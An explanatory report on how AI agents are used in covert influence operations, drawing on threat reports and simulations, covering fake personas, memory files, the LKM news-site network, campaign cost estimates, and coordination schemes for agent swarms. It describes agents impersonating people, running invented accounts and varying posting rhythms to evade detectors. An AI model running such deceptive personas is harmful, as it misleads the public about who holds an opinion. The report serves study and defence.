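# AI agents in covert influence operations: tailored messages at scale, hidden operators and manufactured agreement

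## What covert influence operations are and what AI agents change

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion or behaviour that conceals where it comes from, who pays for it, or that its participants are working together. Governments, political parties, private firms and movements in exile all run such operations, mostly through ordinary means such as social media accounts, news sites, comment sections and sometimes a radio station. Concealment separates an influence operation from advertising or open campaigning. For example, a ministry is running an influence operation if it publishes its view through two hundred invented citizens, rather than under its own name as public relations.

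*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example. Someone creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country, and for a week all of them push the same political view. Each post might be unremarkable, but the number of accounts deceives readers into mistaking one party's message for the opinion of many people.

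The operator is the person or organisation that runs the campaign. The sponsor commissions it or benefits from it, and may be someone else. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites took different political sides depending on who was paying. LKM was the operator and its clients were the sponsors, an arrangement known as influence-for-hire.

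A persona is the invented identity behind a fake account, including its name, history, voice and opinions. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network whose personas included an American political scientist with a doctorate, a women's rights activist and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. A larger group of cruder accounts mostly liked, shared and commented on the personas' posts.

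### Why platforms police behaviour and not truth

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls this kind of activity coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, described networks of accounts that misled others about who they were and what they were doing. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies the term only to sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or look authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. When the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls the activity foreign interference.

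These definitions apply whether or not a post is true. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that the company removes such networks for their deceptive behaviour, whatever they post. One practical reason is that influence operations circulate a lot of accurate material. One network in that report, which Meta attributed to the Russian state-linked organisation ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm, promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, so fact-checking the articles would not have exposed the operation. At the same time, the network ran surveys to measure whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively.

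Facebook's security staff have also seen real people unwittingly post memes made by influence operators, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. A rule against the content would punish those people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms can avoid acting as the central judge of truth by checking whether accounts are authentic and independent.

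Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is best read as a platform's enforcement category, which covers only part of the field. It does not cover a falsehood that a real politician posts under a real name, or covert work that needs no fake accounts. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui who produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic, and passed it off as the work of local journalists. That was an influence operation by any reasonable definition, but its main disguise was a radio station.

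### Bots, troll farms and their limits

Before language models, an operator who wanted to pose as many people could use bots, which are programs that post automatically, or a troll farm, where paid staff run fake accounts by hand. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the weaknesses of both. Bots were repetitive, brittle and bad at conversation. Human staff could converse, but they were expensive and slow, and reaching a new country meant finding people who wrote its language convincingly.

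People repeat themselves, particularly when they manage many accounts on a shift. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) notes that this repetition allowed researchers and platforms to detect the older networks. Schroeder and colleagues use the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter to illustrate how cost and slow revision limited operations that people ran by hand.

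Before language models, an operator had to choose between volume and plausibility, or spend heavily to get some of both. Language models weaken that trade-off. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic could connect its roughly 70 sites to a single operator account. However, most of what Anthropic examined drew little observable engagement. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether those campaigns move public opinion.

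### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given an instruction, it continues with text that fits, such as a comment in colloquial Urdu or two versions of a news story, one for readers on the left and one for readers on the right. By itself, the model only produces text. It cannot log in to a website, and it keeps no record of an exchange once it ends.

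An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so it can carry out a task over many steps. The surrounding software runs the model in a loop. At each step, it gives the model the goal, the notes from earlier steps and the current situation, such as a page of replies to a post. The model returns an action, such as publishing a specific text or opening a specific profile. The software carries it out, adds the result to the notes and repeats the loop.

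The memory can be as simple as a text file. Anthropic found operators who reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions and kept lists of banned words inside their agents. The people producing content did not need to coordinate with or even know each other, because the files already contained the campaign's message.

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts. But anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot see how it is used.

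### Four degrees of automation

Investigators no longer learn much from knowing that a campaign uses AI. Meta found generative AI in every network described in its second report of 2026, with uses ranging from a profile picture to fully automated production. Investigators learn more by asking how much of the work is done without a person. Four degrees of automation cover most of the range, although real operations often span two of them.

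In the least automated operations, a person uses AI to write and does the rest by hand. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media content for a campaign with fabricated US-based and Chinese immigrant personas. The same people were still doing office work and asked for help formatting worksheets, but they had begun to automate some of the work by requesting code for automatic logins.

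In an automated content pipeline, software sends source material to a model in a fixed format and publishes what comes back. LKM's prompts all specified the same output structure, exact character limits and three to four internal links per article, so the text could go onto a website without anyone laying it out. Meta describes a commercial operation based in Israel that used this method for comments. The operation's automated accounts called an AI company's model through a programming interface and mass-produced replies that fitted the posts they appeared under.

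Unlike a pipeline, which follows fixed steps, an agent that runs accounts chooses its next step based on what it finds. Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 2026) that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with minimal human involvement. The reporters cited US officials and security researchers, and described the campaigns as crude.

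The highest degree is the AI swarm, a group of agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to responses and need little human direction. In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues described swarms mostly as an emerging danger. By September, agents had handled every stage of the campaigns in the Times story, from opening accounts to coordinating messages, so those campaigns at least partly fit the definition of a swarm.

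Operators who use AI still rely on older tools. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), they typically combine AI with conventional websites and social media accounts, and some use different models at different points in their work.

### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in the journal *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

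1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to what people reply.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can work across platforms.

To see what each condition excludes, suppose a construction firm wants the invented town of Port Ellery to vote for a new bypass, and hires a consultant who keeps the firm's name secret. The consultant could run the campaign at any of the four degrees.

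In the simplest version, the consultant has eight accounts in the names of invented residents, asks a chatbot for comments and pastes them in. In the pipeline version, a script collects the local news each morning, has a model rewrite every story in favour of the bypass, and publishes the results on three made-up news sites and twenty accounts. In the third version, the consultant sets up one agent with the persona of a retired ferry mechanic called Martin. The agent reads the town's Facebook group, decides when to post, answers objections and records what it has told each person. In the swarm version, two hundred such agents share a record of results, and the consultant reads a summary on Fridays. When posts about children's safety draw warmer replies than posts about jobs, other agents start posting about safety in their own voices, on Facebook and under articles in the local paper.

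| Version | Lasting identity and memory | Shared goal, varied voices | Adapts in real time | Minimal oversight | Can work across platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using AI to write | No, the consultant remembers | By hand | No | No | By hand |
| Content pipeline | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One agent running an account | Yes | No, it works alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, given more logins |
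| Swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The swarm differs from the pipeline because it has memory and adapts in real time. Both need equally little supervision, so "autonomous" is poor shorthand for the difference. The oversight condition is also vague in borderline cases. If the consultant had to approve each new theme but not each post, people could reasonably disagree about whether the oversight was still minimal.

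A bigger gap is that the five conditions don't explain what makes a swarm "malicious". They all describe what the agents can do, and an airline's openly labelled customer-service agents could meet every one. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools might help people who lack time or struggle with the language take part in civic life, provided their use is clearly disclosed and involves no impersonation. The Port Ellery swarm is malicious because its two hundred residents are invented and nobody has told the town.

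The town would have trouble finding out. Olejnik and colleagues note that a swarm can look dispersed when viewed account by account, even though it is coordinated as a whole. Someone who reads only Martin's posts cannot tell whether Martin is the single agent of the third version or one of two hundred.

### Three questions of attribution

Attribution means establishing whether a machine wrote a message, who operates the account, and who sponsors the campaign. The evidence for each comes from a different place, though people often treat them as one question. The company that hosts a model may see the text as the model produces it, but Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once it goes live. A platform sees logins, ad payments and posting patterns. The sponsor may leave no trace with either the model's host or the platform.

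Investigators can know that AI wrote an operation's messages without knowing who was behind them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI knew that the accounts had used its models, but said only that they likely originated in China. Confirming the country would still not establish who ran the accounts or who gave the orders.

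Investigators can also identify the operator before they can confirm that AI was used. Meta attributed a network aimed at audiences in Pakistan to the public relations wing of the country's military, but could say only that the articles on the network's website were "likely AI-assisted". In the LKM case, Anthropic knew that Claude had written the material and which company was behind it. It saw signs that one or more of the company's customers had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government was directing the work.

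Investigators who identify only the operators of a campaign can be misled about who is behind it. Meta removed a network that originated in France and Spain and targeted audiences in France and seven African countries. The investigation led to freelancers who were probably working for individuals in Russia, an arrangement that hid where the campaign came from.

People can also know who sponsored an operation and little else. If a leaked invoice showed that the construction firm had paid for "resident engagement" in Port Ellery, residents would know whose money it was, but not which accounts it had bought, who ran them, or whether a person or a model had written the posts.

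Of the three, machine authorship is the weakest sign of an influence operation. A real resident of Port Ellery might have a chatbot write a letter against the bypass, sign it and never mention the chatbot. Some neighbours might feel cheated, but undisclosed AI use alone does not make an influence operation. The resident exists, holds the opinion and is not hiding a sponsor or any coordination.

A covert influence operation can also run without machine-written text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that 34 of 36 sampled articles under the experts' profiles had come from elsewhere online, and that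 OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content. Fortune (2026) found that some listed experts had died before the institute was founded, and that one listed author had not known the site was using her name. The institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank. If OpenAI is right, the deception relied on borrowed names and copied articles, and ChatGPT helped only with the promotion.

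The hardest cases to classify involve real people. Olejnik and colleagues use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which people use their own accounts to post AI content that someone else has shaped centrally. For example, three hundred genuine supporters of the bypass could each receive a differently worded post every morning and publish it as their own. Their identities are real, so the campaign falls outside Meta's category. Shannon McGregor, a researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, calls enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice". Yet if the supporters hide where the words come from, they conceal the coordination, which is enough to make the campaign an influence operation under the broader definition. Campaigns handed out scripts long before language models existed, but identical posts were easier to recognise than three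 hundred rewordings of the same script.

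## How agents produce a campaign, and what it costs

Rewording a script is one job among many in a campaign. Someone also has to choose the goal, identify the audience, invent personas, get them accounts, publish the content and check whether the campaign worked. Olejnik and colleagues split their simulated campaigns into ten phases, but eight broader stages are enough to follow the real cases. The table lists each stage's inputs and outputs, the work that AI has taken over in at least some operations, and the decisions that people have generally kept.

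| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What AI now does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A sponsor's wish | A target and a few themes | Drafts plans and manuals | What to aim for and what to spend |
| Audience research | Census data, voter records, scraped posts | Groups of people and the issues that might move them | Sorts and summarises | Which groups to pursue |
| Personas | Audience groups, samples of real writing | Names, histories and voices | Writes biographies, imitates style | Whom to invent or impersonate |
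| Accounts | Personas, phone numbers | Accounts with some history | Automates logins and upkeep | Which suppliers to use |
| Writing | Themes, source articles | Posts, articles, scripts | Most of the drafting | The core message, sometimes final approval |
| Publication | Finished material | Public posts | Schedules, posts and replies | Which outlets and partners to use |
| Measurement | Views, replies, removals | A status report | Counts and summarises | What counts as success |
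| Revision | The status report | New instructions | Rewrites and tests variants | Whether to change course or stop |

### From a goal to a cast of characters

People still set the goals. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The user had already chosen six lines of attack, including immigration and the cost of living, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, using five of the six lines of attack.

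A model can do much of the planning once someone has set a goal. People working for three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude to write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and persona systems, work that Anthropic says would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. An operator in Kenya, by contrast, had already settled the political messages and used Claude to turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets.

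Audience research can cover a whole electorate or a few dozen people. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election platform for Malaysia from census data, electoral data and millions of voter records. The platform covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and looked for tensions over race, religion and royalty. Another operation studied individuals. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. Its operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

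The MEK-linked operators also copied a real activist. They had an agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. When operators invent a persona, they have to make up a life for it. In June 2026, OpenAI described a group of Chinese operators who had asked ChatGPT to edit a work report on running Facebook accounts. The report recommended trustworthy personas with a daily life, who would post about lifestyle and current affairs as well as politics.

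Each persona then needs an account, and a new account looks suspicious. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and ran each one for a while before using it in a campaign. Some operators seem to buy accounts that already have a history. A Facebook page called Kenya Watchtower, which carried material from an operation of probable Russian origin, was originally called "Farmtown5".

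### Writing, publishing and counting

Writing is the easiest stage to automate. In Gaibandha District in Bangladesh, one person wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that asked Claude for material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand". Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, all favourable to the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator mainly had to keep the system running, which included rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

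In other campaigns, people still seem to publish posts to daily quotas. One campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A for-hire operator in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help following the campaign's instructions, which required every fake account to post 20 times a day and the operator to send daily progress updates. OpenAI also found one user preparing similar instructions for another worker, including how much to post each day.

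Operators collect many metrics but learn little about whether their campaigns work. The Malaysian platform had dashboards for the likes and views that its own fake accounts generated, including a setting for how many artificial views each target should get. Someone requested a million views for the sitting prime minister's account. Such a figure shows that the system was running, but not that any Malaysian changed their mind. The Chinese law enforcement user did record evidence of low engagement. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received more than 300 shares or comments.

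In their simulation, Olejnik and colleagues run every campaign twice on the same artificial population, once with the operators and once without, and count only the difference in opinion between the two runs. Real operators can't rerun an election without the fake accounts, so they have no such control group. They measure what they can, which is sometimes their own staff's work. The operator behind Radio Lengo Songo had Claude score employees' articles against criteria that included political loyalty, then asked which employees to keep and which to fire.

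Revision can be as small as fixing the grammar. The hashtag in the campaign against Takaichi first appeared in late October in slightly awkward Japanese. In November, accounts were spreading the same memes with a more idiomatic version. In Olejnik and colleagues' design, a manager agent handles revision by reading a summary of the campaign and sending new guidance to the agents that run accounts. In the best-documented real operations, people still do this work. The MEK-linked network, for example, had a committee that approved content and a chain of review from correctors up to managers.

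### How a file keeps hundreds of sessions consistent

A model keeps no record of earlier sessions, so the software around it adds the memory file to the start of every new request. If the file gives the campaign's aim, approved sources and words to avoid, every session starts with the same guidance, no matter which operator runs it.

Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator kept an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with a master file that described its mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". Because the file repeated that mission across hundreds of sessions, one person could run five lines of work at once, including a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, reports from a sham human rights organisation and ghost-written testimony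 for the United Nations Human Rights Council.

The MEK-linked operators used a shared agent called "Viktor". Each workspace on the platform had its own long-term memory files, which the operators added to over time. One operator loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse. The network's output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the movement's own variant, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". An operator has to write such a rule into the memory only once. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing each session, although people still reviewed it.

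All personas can share the same doctrine, but each also needs its own growing record of what it has said. If Martin, the retired ferry mechanic in Port Ellery, tells a neighbour in March that his daughter is a nurse, the software has to save that fact and supply it to the model when the neighbour asks about her in May. Otherwise the model will make up a plausible answer and may say she is a teacher.

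Memory files have drawbacks for their users. A mistake in the file turns up in every session until someone corrects it. The file also records the campaign's purpose on a system that the model's host may be able to inspect. The Deadshot file named the senior officials who were to receive the work.

### LKM Company: seventy newsrooms on one system

LKM Company, the French advertising agency from the previous section, combined these stages in a commercial operation. In mid-2025, it registered the domains for its news sites from France within ten weeks. It ran roughly 70 sites on shared hosting from a single installation of the software. Each site had a matching X account and articles under the names of invented journalists. LKM added more than 250 commenting accounts. It created most of them in June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photos.

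Claude did two jobs for the network. It wrote original articles, and it rewrote real journalists' work with a slant to suit a particular country and political audience. The rewriting took three forms:

- LKM had Claude turn the same source story in opposite ideological directions for different readers.
- It added a political angle to stories that had none.
- It moved stories into unrelated regions and removed their original context.

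LKM also designed the articles to raise the sites' rankings in search engines.

The network published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, where the articles typically supported the government's position on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. There were 318 of these articles, under 4% of the total. If a customer with a stake in that conflict was paying for the Congo articles, much of the rest may have been published to make the sites look like working newsrooms, but this is a guess.

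On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The tone varied by region, and a set of X accounts spread the links at the same time. Seventy independent newsrooms would not coordinate like this. LKM had saved money by running everything from one system, and the shared hosting allowed investigators to tie the sites to a single operator account.

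Anthropic banned the company before the network had built a real audience. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The material had appeared on LKM's sites and matching social media accounts, and Anthropic found no sign that it had spread further.

### What happened when a propaganda site adopted AI

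LKM used AI from the start, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. DC Weekly adopted AI partway through, so its articles before and after can be compared. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were a backdrop for a smaller number of invented stories, such as the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied other outlets almost word for word, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. On 20 September, it began publishing AI rewrites, largely of articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

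The date of the site's switch to a language model is unusually firm because the operators carelessly left notes from the model in published articles, including one that credited OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This comparison is cautious because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline. The leaked notes also showed a model scoring source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

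The subject matter also widened. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the mix of topics in each article, then calculated the entropy of that mix, which is higher when an article spreads more evenly over several topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how varied a typical article was, not how widely the whole site ranged. But the site also drew on a broader set of outlets, and crime and guns took up more of its coverage even after Wack and colleagues accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

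To test quality, they ran an experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Both sets of articles raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and credibility ratings were nearly the same for both sets.

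These findings are easy to overstate. The operators may have changed other things in September 2023, such as their staffing. A difference that falls short of significance does not prove that the two sets were equally persuasive. The older articles were also copied from other outlets, so the AI versions were being compared with those outlets' journalism, not with the operators' own writing. Copying and pasting already took little work, but AI rewriting increased the volume and let the operators give mainstream articles the slant they wanted.

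### The price of 300,000 posts

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 personas that each post 10 times a day, half the rate that the Rudnev campaign required. Over 30 days, they would produce 300,000 posts.

Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges one rate for tokens that go into the model and another for tokens that come out. On 10 October 2026, the price-tracking site CostBench listed GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Google charges $0.25 and $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

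Assume that each post needs 2,000 input tokens, enough for a short persona file, the campaign's themes and the conversation that the persona is joining, and 100 output tokens. The whole campaign then uses 600 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. On GPT-6 Luna, the text costs:

(600 × $0.10) + (30 × $0.50) = $75

An agent that runs an account costs more than this simple pipeline because it also has to read its feed, decide whether to reply and update its notes, and each step is another call to the model. With ten calls per post, each using 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the total rises to $1,950. Much of the input would be the same memory file sent repeatedly, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for input that it has cached from an earlier call. If 4,000 of every 5,000 input tokens qualified for that rate, the total would fall to about $870, plus a separate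 charge for writing to the cache.

The accounts also have a market price. Most platforms send a code by text message to a new user's phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices, mostly from the year to July 2025. The table lists them with the cost of generating the campaign's text.

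| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a simple pipeline | GPT-6 Luna | $75 |
| The same | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $195 |
| Text from agents making ten calls per post | GPT-6 Luna, no caching | $1,950 |
| The same | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no caching | $5,100 |
| 1,000 verifications on X | $0.10 each, global average | $100 |
| 1,000 verifications in the United States | $0.26 each, all platforms | $260 |
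| 1,000 verifications on WhatsApp | $1.02 each, global average | $1,020 |
| 1,000 verifications in Japan | $4.93 each, all platforms | $4,930 |

Either the accounts or the text can be the larger cost, depending on the version of the campaign. For a simple pipeline posting on X, the accounts cost slightly more than the text. With agents and American accounts, the text costs several times more than the accounts. Japanese accounts cost more than twice as much as agents running on GPT-6 Luna, because SIM cards in Japan are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID.

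A Facebook account registered in one country can post about another country's election without most users noticing, so an operator can register accounts wherever verification is cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram, however, show the user's phone number, and with it the country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The Cambridge researchers suspect that demand from influence operations caused the rise. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

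*Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by language models, collected figures on cheap human labour. In Myanmar, trafficking victims who were forced to run scams received the equivalent of $2.13 an hour. Even at that rate, and at two minutes per post, people would need 10,000 hours to write 300,000 posts, which would cost $21,300. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known troll farm, employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The imaginary campaign would publish 70,000 a week, though many of the Russian items, such as blogs and memes, took more work than a short comment.

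The text has become nearly free, but the campaign as a whole has not. The market for fake engagement gives a rough idea of how much the sums above leave out. Surfshark (2026), a privacy software company, found that 1,000 positive comments cost between $93 on YouTube and $287 on Facebook. At those prices, 300,000 comments would cost $27,900 to $86,100. COTSI's *Methodology* cites an older NATO-affiliated study in which €10 bought 200 comments, or €15,000 for 300,000. Some of the gap between these figures and a few hundred dollars is the seller's profit, and the rest presumably pays for things that a per-verification price does not cover.

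Failed attempts can raise the cost of fake accounts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At 21%, a buyer would need about 4,760 attempts to get 1,000 accounts. If the vendor charged for every attempt, those accounts would cost about $1,240 instead of $260. Platforms also remove accounts after operators open them. The campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 in its first few days.

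Supervision costs money too. If someone spent ten seconds approving each of the 300,000 posts, the review would take 833 hours. At the Myanmar rate, that would cost about $1,775, many times the cost of the text from a simple pipeline. A political consultant would charge far more. The operator can skip the review, but then nobody catches leaked notes like those that appeared on DC Weekly.

Ambitious campaigns can have much larger budgets. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, edited proposals for covert campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large public events. The most expensive had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, which cheaper text would barely reduce.

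Reach is harder to buy than any of this. The same user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, at almost no cost, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

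## How many agents are coordinated

The Rybar-linked user could coordinate several accounts by generating all their tweets with one prompt. Agents that write their own posts need another way to push the same message without contradicting or duplicating each other. A central controller can assign the posts, the agents can work from shared notes or a common plan, or each agent can react only to what it sees on the platform, including the other agents' posts.

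### Three ways to run two hundred residents

Suppose Port Ellery's council publishes a study showing that the bypass would make the harbour noisier, and the consultant's two hundred agents have to respond.

With a central controller, one program reads the study, checks what each account has been doing and sends out tasks. Martin, the retired ferry mechanic, gets an instruction to reply in the harbour group before noon and mention the lorries outside the school. Each agent reports to the controller and gets its tasks from it, so Martin's agent needs no information about the others. If the platform bans Martin, the controller gives the task to another account. If the controller breaks, no new tasks arrive, and the agents stop posting or keep following old ones. The most likely visible sign is timing, as when LKM's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. However, Schroeder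 and colleagues warn that agents with varied posting rhythms could escape older detectors that look for synchronised posting.

When agents share notes, each one chooses its own posts but first reads a common file of what the others have tried and how people responded. Banning Martin does the campaign little harm, because his notes stay in the file. Deleting the file would leave two hundred agents with the same goal but no way to learn from each other's failures. Accounts coordinated this way may use different words and post at different hours, but change their argument at around the same time. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks in Africa, lists such synchronised changes of framing among the signs that researchers should measure.

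Agents without a private channel can coordinate only through the platform. Martin's agent sees that a post by an invented school secretary is getting warm replies, so it shares the post and adds a similar story. It may have a list of its teammates, or it may just favour posts that suit its goal. No single agent is essential, but if the platform stopped showing the agents each other's posts, each would be working alone. Observers see a group of accounts that keep following one another and sharing and answering each other's posts. Real supporters of the bypass would do much the same, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users can converge on similar behaviour without coordinating.

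Campaigns can combine these arrangements. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to adapt locally and synchronise with a central node from time to time. People can also do part of the work, as the committee that approved content for the MEK-linked network did.

### Is a leader worth having?

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, compared groups of malicious agents with and without a leader on a simulated social network. They placed 100 agents instructed to spread misinformation among 900 ordinary simulated users. In one version, a leader agent monitored the group's progress and broadcast tasks, such as boosting a neglected topic. In the other, each agent could recognise its teammates' posts and decide for itself whether to support them.

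Over ten runs of each version, the leaderless groups got more likes, reposts and favourable comments from the ordinary users. Ren and colleagues think this is because agents under a leader started to behave alike, while leaderless agents tried more things. The result may depend as much on the leader's ability as on having a leader. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a more capable leader might have assigned more varied tasks.

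The leaderless agents also had information beyond the feed. Agents in the simulation wrote short "reflections" on what had worked and could read their teammates' reflections, so the experiment compared coordination by a leader with coordination through both shared notes and observation. When Ren and colleagues removed the teammates' reflections, the groups did less harm and adapted less well. When the researchers grouped all 1,000 users by the content of their reflections, the malicious agents tended to cluster together. A real platform would not have that evidence, because it has access to an account's posts but not to its agent's private notes.

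### Ten agents and a list of names

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how much agents need to share to coordinate. They simulated a network similar to X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against.

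The researchers ran the campaign under three regimes:

- **Common goal:** each campaign agent had the objective but no information about its teammates.
- **Teammate awareness:** each agent also had the names of the other nine.
- **Collective decision-making:** every five steps, the agents reviewed their results and each proposed three strategies. A separate "orchestrator" agent counted the proposals, ranked the five most useful and sent them back to the group.

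Each regime ran three times, for 50 steps each time. The table gives the average results for the ten campaign agents. Density is the share of all possible links between them that they made by commenting or re-sharing, and reciprocity measures how many of those links went both ways. The two similarity scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
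|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of their original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On the first four measures, giving agents a list of names had about as much effect as regular deliberation and voting. The agents' stated reasons suggest that they had less need to deliberate because they could see what their teammates were doing and whether it worked. One agent explained that it was re-sharing a post because it "strongly supports my teammate's message", and others copied messages that had already done well.

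Orlando and colleagues write that the agents got no coordination guidelines, but in their appendix they describe the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". This weakens the result, because the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to work with them.

Deliberation also had little room to improve on the list. Ten agents can form only 90 one-way links, and at a density of 0.89 they had already formed about 80. On the last measure in the table, where scores were far from the maximum, names alone produced less than half of the total gain, and deliberation added a statistically significant further gain.

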